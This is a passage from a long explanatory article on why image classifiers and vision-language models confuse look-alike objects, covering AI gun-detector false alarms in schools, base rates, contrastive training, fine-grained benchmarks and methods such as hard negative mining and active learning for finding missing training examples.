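So more than 99% of this detector's alerts are false, although it correctly classifies 99,999 of every 100,000 harmless sightings. The calculation uses no information about training data. The table shows how precision changes with the false-alarm rate over 100 days in which ten guns appear.

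| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Guns found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 9 | 90% |

For half of its alerts to be real, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 11 million. A builder could hardly verify this, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 11 million takes about 33 million independent sightings without a false alarm. This figure comes from the same 3/e rule that gives the number of images needed to encounter a rare case.

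The table's numbers are invented, so the first row is close to the inspector general's figure of under 1% only by coincidence, and the table can't be used to estimate Omnilert's actual false-alarm rate. The calculation does show that nearly all of a detector's alerts can be false even if it was not badly trained.

Rarity also affects how to read a single alert. According to the complaint, as Matthews reports, the software estimated a 90% probability of a firearm at Kenwood. Like the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier, such a number depends on the mix of images used in training. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of pictures with and without guns, and its 90% is accurate for that mix. The picture then multiplies the odds of a gun by nine. If only one sighting in ten million involves a gun, the resulting odds are 9 to ten million, or a little under one in a million. A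 reviewer who took the 90% at face value would be far too confident.

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the attacker fired. The student also alleges that the company did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visible portion of a weapon limit detection. No court has established any of this, but a company that expects to be blamed for a missed gun has good reason to tolerate many false alarms.

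Schools that buy such a system therefore need people to check its alerts. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), an interim report to the state legislature, found that four of Maryland's 24 school systems used AI video detection and six were considering it. It states that no weapon detector in use or under consideration is fully accurate, that alerts for non-weapons are "not uncommon", and that a person has to verify every alert. In the imaginary district, that person sees about 111 false alarms for each real gun. Long runs of false alarms might make reviewers careless when a real gun appears. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law worries about the opposite problem, that reviewers tend to trust an automated alert against the evidence. The Kenwood reviewer who forwarded the image may have done so, though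 the picture may also really have looked like a gun.

### What would show a gap in the training data

Neither Omnilert nor ZeroEyes has made its training set public, so outsiders cannot do the simplest check, which is to count the pictures labelled "not a gun" that show someone holding a shiny packet or a musical instrument. Nor can they count how many of those were taken in evening light by cameras mounted high on a wall. If either count is zero, the training data has a gap. A few hundred such pictures would make a gap less likely but would not rule it out, because a network can memorise exceptions and still get new ones wrong.

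A log of false alarms sorted by object would help too. Suppose that in the imaginary district 1% of sightings include a foil packet, and packets cause six of the ten daily false alarms. The false-alarm rate would be one in 1,667 for packets and about one in 250,000 for everything else, a ratio of roughly 150. That would show that this detector is especially prone to errors on packets. It wouldn't prove that the training data lacked examples of them, since even the best possible detector would make more mistakes on packets than on empty hands.

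Retraining is a stronger test. The builder trains one copy of the detector with added pictures of hand-held packets, correctly labelled, and another with the same number of randomly chosen gun-free pictures. The builder then tests both copies on footage of packets and guns from cameras that supplied none of the training images. If the first copy raises fewer false alarms than the second and detects as many guns, the missing packets were at least part of the problem. If both copies improve equally, the detector needed more data in general. If the first copy ignores packets but also starts to miss guns, it may have become less likely to flag anything shiny.

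More labeled training images don't help if the image to be classified lacks the detail needed to tell two objects apart. At low resolution, a folded packet and a small pistol can produce nearly the same pixels. The remedy would be a sharper camera or a few more seconds of video.

The evidence from Kenwood is mixed on whether the still image contained enough information to tell the packet from a gun. Omnilert's reviewer took the object for a gun, and Mitchell maintained afterwards that it still looked like one to most people. However, officials needed no more than two minutes to cancel the alert, and Allen saw a bag of chips in the image. Allen already knew what he had been holding, though, and Omnilert had sent the district a short video with the still, which may have made the object identifiable when the still alone did not. A fair test would mix the still with pictures of real guns and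 other hand-held objects and show them to people who know nothing of the case. If they reliably identified the packet, the still contained enough information for a better-trained detector to identify it too.

### X-rays, where researchers could look

In medical imaging, by contrast, researchers have been able to carry out some of these checks because large collections of chest X-rays are public. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for the problem that arises when a label covers several subgroups and the classifier does much worse on some of them than its average suggests. For example, their collapsed-lung classifier did worse on patients without a chest drain. Drains were so common in its test set that a program looking only for drains could have found four out of five cases while missing every patient who had not yet been treated.

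The classifier's poorer results on untreated patients do not prove that it relied on the drain, since the visibility of the collapse may also differ between treated and untreated patients. Testing it on patients who have no collapse but have a drain for another reason, such as fluid around the lung, would settle the question. High scores for these patients would show that the classifier uses the drain.

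The evidence for shortcuts is more direct in systems built to detect COVID-19 in X-rays, which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. Early in the pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of infected patients, so they commonly took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. Every systematic difference between the two collections then predicted the diagnosis, including differences in equipment, patients' posture and the lettering that radiographers put on images.

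DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on data assembled in this way. The area under the ROC curve was above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but below 0.8 on X-rays from other sources. Such a drop could have several causes, so they also examined what the networks relied on. One of their methods was to use a second kind of network to turn positive images into convincing negatives and see what changed. The changes included text markers and the edges of the picture, where there is no lung.

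Here, unlike at Kenwood, the origin of the training images was known, and so was the flaw in how researchers had combined them, so it is possible to identify the missing contrasting cases. These were X-rays of uninfected patients from the hospitals that supplied the COVID-19 images. A network that had learned to recognise the hospital would have got these wrong.

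## Whether training on billions of web images removes the confusion

An obvious remedy for errors caused by missing contrasting cases is to train on a collection broad enough to include them. Many vision-language models learn from hundreds of millions or even billions of captioned web images. A collection of that size almost certainly includes foxes, destroying angels and people holding crisp packets. But a picture of a fox helps a model tell foxes from dogs only if the caption identifies the animal and the training procedure compares the two categories. Both happen less often than the size of the collection suggests.

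### Learning from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, introduced a design that later models followed. It has two encoders, one for images and one for captions, which produce lists of numbers of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together. To classify a new picture, the model compares the picture's list with those of captions such as "a photo of a fox" and "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption with the most similar list.

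The training procedure works through the collection in batches. Let u_i be the list for the i-th image in a batch and v_i the list for its caption, both scaled to length 1, so that the product u_i · v_i measures their similarity. For a batch of N pairs, the contrastive loss on image i is

L_i = −log [ e^(u_i · v_i / τ) / Σ_j e^(u_i · v_j / τ) ]

The sum runs over all N captions in the batch, and τ, the temperature, is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity. The formula is an ordinary classifier's loss with the batch's captions as the categories. A second loss of the same form compares each caption with all N images. A classifier with labels for dogs and foxes compares the two on every picture, but CLIP compares them only when captions for both are in the same batch.

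Even birdwatchers mix up the common tern and the Arctic tern, two seabirds. Suppose a picture of a common tern has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption, 0.29 to a caption that names the Arctic tern, and 0.10 to every unrelated caption, with τ at 0.01 and a batch of 32,768 pairs. If no caption in the batch names the Arctic tern, the right caption gets 99.99% of the sum and the loss is 0.00007, so there is almost nothing to correct. One Arctic tern caption lowers that share to 73% and raises the loss to 0.31. Gradient descent pushes the picture away from each wrong caption in proportion to that caption's share of the sum, so it pushes over 5,000 times as hard against the Arctic tern caption as against the other 32,766 wrong captions combined.

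The model can still learn to give the two terns different lists of numbers if their pictures never appear in the same training batch, because training moves each picture's list towards that of its own caption. But no term in the loss then penalises the model for giving the two terns nearly identical lists.

### How rarely look-alikes meet

If one pair in 10 million has a caption that names the Arctic tern, the chance that a random batch contains at least one is

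1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^32,768 ≈ 0.33%

So only about one in 300 pictures of a common tern would share a batch with an Arctic tern. Common terns may be just as rare in the collection. In one pass through M pairs, the expected number of meetings between categories with frequencies p and q is M × N × p × q. With a billion pairs and both terns at one in 10 million, that is

10⁹ × 32,768 × 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.33

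Each of the two tern species appears about 100 times in this hypothetical collection, but they probably never appear in the same training batch. If dogs and cats each made up one image-caption pair in 1,000, there would be about 33 million pairings of a dog example with a cat example in the same batch. Ten times as much data would produce only about three such pairings for the terns. The calculation assumes random batches, and developers can avoid the problem by adding captions for look-alikes.

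*Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (Cai, Frankle and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the difficult comparisons matter when a network trains on ImageNet photographs without captions. The network had to match two altered versions of the same photograph and tell them apart from versions of other photographs, called negatives. The researchers ranked each photograph's negatives by similarity to it and kept only some of them in the loss. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use the network's features to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories.

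| Negatives kept | Accuracy lost, compared with keeping all |
|---|---|
| Hardest 5% | 0.7 points |
| Next hardest 5% | 15 points |
| Third hardest 5% | 47 points |
| Easiest 95% | about 5 points |

Training with only the hardest 5% of comparison images gave nearly the same accuracy as using the full set, and these images tended to come from categories related to the photograph's own. Removing the hardest 0.1% raised accuracy from 64.8% to 66.3% at a low temperature but made almost no difference at the usual one. Those harmful images showed the same category as the photograph, so the loss was pushing apart pictures that belonged together.

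The exact percentages may not carry over to web captions. ImageNet has only 1,000 categories, many of them closely related, so training on it constantly involves difficult negatives. These are much less common when a model is trained on random web pages.

### Captions that say only "bird"

The tern calculation also assumed that captions name the species. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) give an example of one that doesn't, from the training data of LLaVA, an open vision-language model: "a small brown bird drinking water from a puddle". The caption is accurate but fits dozens of species. If only one photographer in 20 names the tern, the useful pairs for each species fall from 100 to five in a billion, and the expected number of meetings falls by a factor of 400.

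Vague captions can also mislead the model. If a tern and a gull in the same batch are both captioned "a bird on the beach", the loss pulls both pictures towards that description. It also treats each picture's caption as wrong for the other picture, even though the caption fits, much like the same-category negatives in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

Many vision-language models that answer questions in words, including LLaVA, join an image encoder like CLIP's to a language model through a small network called a connector. Yu and colleagues examined how the connector affects fine detail by training simple classifiers on LLaVA's image features before and after it. They then retrained the connector with text that named the exact category in each picture.

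| Collection | Before connector | After, ordinary captions | After, exact names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 79.8% | 73.2% | 75.1% |
| Dogs | 81.2% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Cars | 87.6% | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| Food | 94.3% | 93.4% | 94.3% |
| Clothes | 69.9% | 67.3% | 67.8% |

The connector lowered scores by 3.4 points on average. Exact names recovered a little under half of that loss overall, most of it for dogs but less than a third for birds. Coarse captions therefore explain only part of the drop. Yu and colleagues suggest that some of the rest comes from forcing image features to fit a space built for text.

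The same researchers found that LLaVA's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about bird species ranged from about 30% to nearly 90%, depending on the species. After further training on equal numbers of examples per species, the model did well on all of them, so the species it had failed on were not too hard to learn. The original training data hardly mentioned any of these species, so the researchers attribute the uneven results largely to what the underlying language model had already learned from text.

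### From class to species

Yu and colleagues' benchmark, FG-BMK, contains 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images from 13 collections. The test most relevant to look-alikes has questions about the same birds at several levels of biological classification. At each level, the wrong options come from the same parent group as the right answer. For example, the choice might be between birds and insects for class, albatrosses and gulls for genus, and black-footed and Laysan albatrosses for species.

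InternVL3, an open model from 2025, answered 99.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly at class level, 90.8% at genus level and 61.2% at species level. On yes-or-no questions about species, it scored 62.5%, where guessing would score 50%. The version tested is small by current standards, with about 7 billion weights. Its scores varied by only about a point across ten wordings of the questions.

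In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models on ten groups of organisms and asked them to give the names unaided. Average accuracy fell from 72.5% for the phylum, the broadest group tested, to 12.3% for the scientific name. Answering "Chordata", the phylum of animals with backbones, for every picture would already score 50% on phylum. BioCLIP-2, a specialist model, got 54.4% of the scientific names right, twice as many as the best of the 18. However, it chose from a fixed list, and the test pictures came from its own training collection.

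Larger commercial models have had trouble with this task too. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of 3,442 bird species, with identifications agreed on by volunteers on the website iNaturalist. When asked only for the species, GPT-5 was right 10.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.7%. For the genus, they were right 45.6% and 52.8% of the time. Both models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. The collection also covers many rare species, which makes the task harder than identifying garden birds. Every model did better when the candidates were limited to species that live near where the photograph was taken, so context was good evidence in this case.

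A model can score low on a species without confusing it with a look-alike. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026), which tests models small enough to run on field equipment, separates two kinds of failure. Accuracy on the mule deer was 3.1% because the models confused it with another species in the same genus. Accuracy on the aardvark was 17.1%, but the wrong answers were scattered across unrelated animals. Few other animals look like an aardvark, so the models had probably learned too little about it. More aardvark pictures might fix that, but more mule deer pictures would help less if their captions said only "deer".

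### Models that trail their own image encoders

Some of the missing detail is present in the image encoder but does not reach the answer. Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, tested 15 open vision-language models with 7 to 13 billion weights on ImageNet and on collections of flowers, pets and food. For each picture, they offered the right name and the four most plausible wrong ones, which they found with a separate CLIP model. The same test also works on the vision-language models' image encoders alone, by picking the name most similar to the picture.

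Molmo, a model that does well on general visual questions, scored 68.4% on the fine-grained test, while its CLIP encoder scored 86.7%. Even the best model tested, Qwen2-VL, scored 4.6 points below its encoder. General ability predicted these scores poorly. CogVLM and a version of LLaVA both averaged about 48% on ordinary visual questions, but CogVLM scored 77.3% on the fine-grained test and the LLaVA version scored 58.1%.

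Ghosh and colleagues built 22 variants of LLaVA, changing one part or training step at a time. A better language model raised both the fine-grained and general scores by about 7.5 points. A better image encoder added 4.5 points to the fine-grained score and only 1.2 to the general one, provided they had first trained the connector on captions. Updating the language model's weights during caption training, instead of freezing them, added another 5.5 points to the fine-grained score without lowering the general one. How developers join the parts therefore affects fine-grained scores even when the image data stays the same.

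FG-BMK provides further evidence from satellite photographs of 27 types of aircraft. A simple classifier trained on LLaVA's image features identified 94.8% of them, but LLaVA itself got only 60.3% of the multiple-choice questions right. The classifier had the harder task of choosing among all 27 types, although it had also learned from labelled examples. The features contained enough information to tell the aircraft apart, but LLaVA often failed to connect them to the right names.

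A model may also fail to produce a name that it can pick from a list. In the tests by Rayeed and colleagues, models gave the right common name for 3.9% of pictures unaided and for 64.5% when choosing from four options, where guessing would give 25%. The higher figure overstates how well the models separate close relatives, because the wrong options came from the same class but not necessarily the same genus, so many were easy to rule out.

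The list of answer options can also cause errors. *From Glance to Focus* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pictures that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had labelled wrongly. The researchers kept the right name and the model's wrong choice on the list, and replaced or removed the other names. The model then corrected a substantial share of its answers. Some of these corrections may be luck, since a model that guesses between two names is right half the time. But the model also corrected errors when the researchers moved the right name closer to the top of the list or told it which differences to look for. At least some look-alike errors therefore depend on how the question is asked, and not only on missing training images.

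A misleading suggestion in the question can cause even more errors. When Yu and colleagues added a false remark, such as that the bird seemed to be a black-footed albatross, the same model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about birds fell from 71.5% to 28.7%. Heavily blurring the pictures lowered it by only about six points. Someone who asks whether a mushroom is the edible species they hope for may get a worse answer than someone who asks what it is.

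### What scale adds

Yu and colleagues found little sign that larger collections or larger networks gradually solve the problem in image encoders. They compared three sizes of DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions, by training simple classifiers on its features. Average accuracy rose by 0.6 points from the smallest to the middle size, and by another 0.3 from the middle to the largest. EVA-CLIP, which learned from over 2 billion web pairs, did no better than DINOv2, which learned from 142 million carefully selected images. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of careful selection because the two models also differ in their training method, but it does show that a much larger collection does not guarantee better results.

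Whole vision-language models benefit more from size. The table shows results from Rayeed and colleagues for smaller and larger versions of three model families.

| Model | Billions of weights | Correct class | Correct scientific name |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 8 | 49.7% | 12.4% |
| InternVL3 | 38 | 68.3% | 18.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 8 | 53.1% | 7.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 38 | 63.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 | 68.0% | 20.2% |
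| Qwen3-VL | 32 | 61.5% | 24.4% |

The paper concludes that scale helps mostly with coarse groups, because both InternVL families gained two to three times as many points on class as on scientific name. In relative terms, though, InternVL3 improved more on species. The larger model named 50% more species correctly than the smaller one, while its score on class was just over a third higher. Qwen3-VL got better at species and worse at classes with scale. Scale does help with species, but the larger InternVL3 still gets four out of five scientific names wrong.

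Specialised training remains more effective for a fixed list of categories. Yu and colleagues compared vision-language models with the best systems designed for each image collection. Some of the models had extra training on the collection and answered in words. In other cases, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' image features.

| Collection | Answers in words | Classifier on features | Specialised system |
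|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 85.6% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Dogs | 86.5% | 90.5% | 97.3% |
| Cars | 90.6% | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| Food | 95.3% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| Aircraft | 66.2% | 78.9% | 95.4% |

The systems in all three columns had labelled examples of the categories, so missing examples cannot explain the gaps. The specialised systems often have components for comparing small parts of an object, which probably helps them distinguish aircraft that differ in a few details of the fuselage.

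Yet the table also contains the best argument for broad training. On birds, a simple classifier on general-purpose features comes within 1.5 points of a system designed for the task. In the tests by Ghosh and colleagues, an ordinary CLIP model sorted pictures into 102 kinds of flower with 75.2% accuracy from the names alone, without any labelled examples from that collection. A developer with a few hundred pictures of dogs and foxes would do much better starting from such a model than from random weights. Broad training gives the model most of the visual features it needs, and a modest number of well-chosen labels can then be used to train it to rely on the relevant ones.

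### The strongest models

FG-BMK includes two commercial models from 2026, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their accuracy also fell as the categories became finer, and Yu and colleagues report that every model they tested struggled with closely related species. They give exact figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the related task of identifying the features that distinguish one bird from another.

| Feature of the bird | InternVL3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
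|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 47.4% | 47.2% | 61.2% |
| Patterns | 50.1% | 56.1% | 65.0% |
| Shapes | 31.0% | 48.8% | 47.2% |
| Bill length | 71.0% | 71.8% | 86.0% |
| Size | 52.6% | 52.7% | 55.9% |

The newer Gemini model improved considerably on colours, patterns and bill length, but not on shapes. Some of its errors may be disagreements over labels, since people do not always agree on whether a wing is brown or buff.

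Results on food photographs are similar. In *OliveGemma* (2026), a model with 3 billion weights and extra training on food reached 93.0% accuracy, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best commercial model tested, reached 74.8%. The commercial models had no extra training, and several were the cheaper versions in their families, so the result supports specialised training but doesn't show how well the best general models would do.

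Models trained on billions of web images do well on familiar subjects. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on everyday tasks in August 2026. Of the 11 kinds of task, naming birds from web photographs was one of the two with the highest scores. However, the test had only ten birds, and a well-known bird in a clear photograph has probably appeared under its own name in many captions.

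Models released since then are even stronger. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one earlier model got wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models, led by GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The paper also groups the questions into sets of four close variants and counts a set as solved only if a model answers all four correctly on each of four tries. The five models solved 86% of the sets on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved 92%.

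The questions test counting, colour, position and reading more than naming similar categories, so a high score does not prove that a model can tell two terns apart. But across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its consistent score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

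The top five models' errors also tend to recur on particular questions. If the errors were spread at random over all tries, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time, but the actual figure is 86%. Asking a model the same question about a picture again is therefore a less useful check on its answer than one might expect.

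## Finding the missing examples

A developer who wants to correct a look-alike error has to know which pictures the training set lacks. Labelling random images is a slow way to find out. If contrasting cases make up one in 10,000 images, a person has to label about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Most faster methods use a trained classifier to choose which pictures a person should look at.

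### Collecting false alarms

The oldest of these methods is hard negative mining. A hard negative is a negative example that the current model mistakes, or nearly mistakes, for the target. A developer mining them for a dog detector would work in a loop:

1. Train the detector on dog pictures and a random set of other pictures.
2. Run it over a much larger pool of images.
3. Collect the images that it labels "dog" with high confidence.
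4. Check them by eye and set aside any that do show a dog.
5. Add the rest to the negative set, retrain, and start again from step 2.

In the invented example, the detector accepted 140 of 1,000 animal pictures, of which 90 showed dogs, 40 showed foxes and 10 showed something else. Checking those 140 pictures turns up 40 foxes, while checking 140 random ones would turn up about seven. Step 4 is essential because adding all 140 pictures to the negative set would label 90 dogs "not dog".

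In *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016), Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick trace the method to Sung and Poggio's work on face detection in the mid-1990s. Detectors that scan a photograph patch by patch can process 100,000 background patches for every object, too many to train on. Sung and Poggio therefore began with a small set of background patches and added others that the detector mistook for faces.

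In 2005, Dalal and Triggs used the same idea to detect pedestrians. They trained a detector with 12,180 random patches from 1,218 photographs without people, then searched the same photographs exhaustively for false alarms. Nobody had to check the results, because any person detected in these photographs was an error. Retraining with the false alarms added improved detection by about 5% at a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 patches, and further rounds made little difference.

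In 2010, Felzenszwalb and colleagues proved that, for support vector machines, a version of the method produces the same classifier as training on every example. Their procedure repeatedly drops easy examples from the working set and adds hard ones. The proof relies on the fact that a support vector machine's boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it or on the wrong side of it. Developers of early neural networks used a version without such a proof, and usually ran it only once.

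Modern networks need hundreds of thousands of small training steps, so stopping to scan a pool of examples would slow training badly. Shrivastava and colleagues moved the search inside each step, which uses two photographs with about 2,000 candidate regions each. The network computes the loss on every region, discards near-duplicates, and adjusts its weights using only the 64 regions with the highest loss in each photograph. The table shows the effect on average precision, averaged over categories. COCO's scores are lower partly because its measure is stricter.

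| Test collection | Ordinary training | Online mining |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 67.2 | 69.9 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007, more training images | 70.0 | 74.6 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| COCO | 19.7 | 22.6 |

Part of the gain came from considering more regions. When the researchers trained on all the regions instead of the hardest ones, the first score in the table rose to 68.7. The benefit also varied by category. On VOC 2007, the score for bottles rose from 37.8 to 46.5, while the score for aeroplanes fell from 74.6 to 71.2. The researchers do not establish why.

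Online mining selects only from regions of photographs already in the training set, so it cannot find a fox if none of those photographs shows one. It makes better use of rare contrasting cases, but a developer who has none needs a wider pool of photographs.

### Missed labels and one model's errors

Mining also tends to pick out labelling mistakes. If annotators overlooked a car, the region containing it counts as background, and a good detector's correct detection there is counted as a false alarm. The problem grows as the detector improves. Suppose that 20 of 100,000 background regions contain an overlooked car and that the detector finds 18 of them. If it also reports cars in 1% of the regions without one, the overlooked cars make up under 2% of its apparent false alarms. If that rate falls to 0.01%, there are about ten real false alarms and 18 overlooked cars, so almost two thirds of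 the mined examples have the wrong label. Cai and colleagues found a similar problem among the very hardest negatives on ImageNet.

A hard negative is hard only for a particular model. After retraining, the detector may reject the foxes it used to accept but start accepting coyotes, so the loop scans the pool again. A collection of one model's mistakes can therefore go out of date quickly.

### Errors made with high confidence

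In active learning, the model chooses which examples a person labels. The simplest version picks the images the model is least sure about, which with two categories are those with predicted probabilities nearest 50%. This saves a lot of labelling if the model has learned roughly the right rule and only the exact position of the boundary is uncertain. It works poorly if the model has learned a shortcut, because a shortcut can produce wrong answers with high confidence.

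In the calculation with water birds and land birds, a training set with no exceptions gives weights of 1.5 for the background and 0.5 for the bird's shape after one step. A water bird against a blank sky has a background value of 0 and a shape value of 1, so it scores 0.5, and the classifier gives "water bird" a probability of 62%. A water bird on land scores 1.5 × (−3) + 0.5 = −4, which gives "land bird" a probability of 98.2%. A developer who labels the least certain pictures first would start with the blank skies and go through every faint or mixed background before reaching the water birds on land. Labelling the blank skies would help the classifier a little, since only shape can explain their labels, but the budget could easily run out before anyone saw a clear error.

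In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) use the established term "unknown unknowns" for confident errors caused by whole subclasses missing from the training data. The classifier makes this kind of error when it labels the fox "dog" with 94% confidence.

Another form of active learning is to train several models and have people label the images on which the models disagree. This can catch errors that a single model makes with confidence, but not if all the models have learned the same shortcut.

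### Failures that people find

People can search for a classifier's confident errors using knowledge that its training set lacks. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find web pages that a classifier of offensive content would get wrong, and paid more when the classifier was more confident in its error. A zoologist trying to fool a dog detector, for example, would probably try a fox within minutes. The method depends on searchers imagining the failure, and they are unlikely to think of traces left by JPEG compression.

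A language model can list things that resemble the target, and the developer can then search for pictures of them to add to the training data. The list may still leave out an important look-alike.

Olson and colleagues built a display that helps people find missing examples by comparing training images with new images from use. A network estimates how probable each new image is under the training distribution relative to the distribution in use, P_train/P_use, and ranks the images from lowest ratio to highest. When the user selects one, the display shows similar training images on one side and similar new images on the other, so that a feature found only among the new ones stands out.

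The researchers tested the display on 60 people, using celebrity portraits. They removed certain features, such as hats or smiles, from the 5,000 training images and gave each person 10 to 20 minutes per task to work out what was missing. The display had four versions, and 15 people tried each version on each task. With the best version, all 15 noticed that hats were missing and 13 noticed the missing smiles, but only seven noticed the missing glasses, six the facial hair and four the neckties. People can easily overlook a small detail even with good tools. Portraits are also an easy subject because everyone knows how faces can vary.

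The comparison does not use the classifier's confidence, so it can reveal gaps in the training data that cause confident errors. It can also reveal differences that don't cause errors. For example, if a classifier already handles hats correctly, labelling more pictures of hats wastes the budget.

### From single failures to groups

A list of several hundred errors is hard to act on until someone notices what they have in common. An error slice is a coherent subgroup of the data on which a model does badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found error slices with the help of a radiologist's finer labels. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, looks for slices automatically. It uses a model trained on images and text to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then groups pictures that are alike in content, correct label and the classifier's answer. The same model turns text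 into comparable numbers, so Domino can also propose a phrase that describes each group.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which slice of the data the classifier failed on. Domino identified the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It needs labelled test images that already include the failures, so it can't find errors on foxes if the test set contains no foxes.

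A developer who has found a few failures can search for more pictures like them. In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) tried this on 160 ImageNet categories that were difficult for 20 accurate networks. They took test photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same categories, and picked out those that a ResNet-50 mislabelled. They used 1,031 of these errors as seeds for the search and kept 719 errors from another part of the collection to measure the result.

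For their pool, they searched the photo site Flickr for every synonym of each category's name. After they had removed pictures too similar to the test images, 952,022 were left. They used an encoder called DINO to turn each image x into a list of numbers Φ(x), and measured the difference between two images x and z as

‖Φ(x) − Φ(z)‖²

For each seed, they took the 46 closest images from the search results for the seed's category. They added these images, 47,426 in total, to the training set and trained a new ResNet-50. For comparison, they trained other networks after adding either the whole pool or 47,426 images chosen at random from the same categories.

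The network trained with similar images corrected 29.6% of the 719 held-out errors, against 20.2% for the one trained with random images. The original network scores 0% on this measure because the researchers chose images it had got wrong. Any retrained network will correct some old errors by luck and make new ones elsewhere, because even copies that differ only in their random seed often give different answers.

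Singla and colleagues' percentages are enough to count both kinds of change. The part of ImageNet-V2 where the original network made the 719 errors has 1,668 photographs from the 160 categories, so the network classified the other 949 correctly.

| Images added | Old errors corrected | New errors | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 166 | 217 | −51 |
| 47,426 at random | 145 | 113 | +32 |
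| 47,426 similar to the seeds | 213 | 97 | +116 |

By this count, choosing similar images has a larger advantage than the headline percentages indicate. The whole pool did harm because many Flickr results don't show what the search term names. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the whole pool lowered accuracy on the 160 categories from 62.9% to 49.2%, while the similar images raised it to 64.6%.

Without the restriction to a seed's own search results, the search for pictures like a misclassified king snake returned similar scenes with no king snake in them, which would have entered the training set labelled "king snake". The researchers were collecting more positives for each category. To collect negatives, a developer could start from a fox that the classifier had labelled "dog", look for similar pictures among the search results for "fox", and label them "not dog". Search results without a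 fox would matter less there, since "not dog" is still correct for an empty field, but it would be wrong for a fox hunt with hounds.

### Asking when the training data leaves a case undecided

All of these searches start from an observed error or difference, or from someone's guess. A more ambitious aim is for the classifier itself to detect when its training data fits more than one rule. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call this inductive ambiguity identification. Given training pictures like those in the tank story, the classifier should detect that one kind of tank appears only in sunshine and the other only under cloud, and ask the user which difference matters. It should ask only when necessary, because a system that asks about everything saves the user no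 work.

KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning is one approach with a guarantee. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes it as a game in which the learner keeps every rule that has done well so far. When a new image arrives, the learner compares the probabilities given by the surviving rules. If they all lie within a small tolerance ε of one another, it gives an answer. Otherwise it returns a symbol for "ambiguous", receives a label from a person, and narrows down the rules. The learner loses if any answer is off by more than ε, and the aim is to avoid losing while requesting only a limited number of labels.

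In the example of the seven mushroom rules, the answers are yes or no, and a label eliminates every rule it contradicts. All seven rules remain after the labels for the white button mushroom and the fly agaric. They disagree about the destroying angel, the fool's funnel and the chestnut mushroom, so the learner asks about each when it appears. Every question eliminates at least one rule, so the learner asks at most six. If one of the seven rules is correct, the learner never gives a wrong answer.

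That is a strong condition. Both rules that remain after the chestnut mushroom example classify the poisonous yellow stainer as edible, so the learner would label it "edible" without requesting the correct label.

Adding more rules makes it more likely that the correct one is included, but also creates more disagreements. With 20 yes-or-no features and any rule allowed, there are over a million possible combinations, and the surviving rules disagree about every one the learner has not yet seen. Taylor and colleagues note that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple sets of rules, such as small finite sets or linear rules with few variables. Neural networks can represent a far more complex set of rules.

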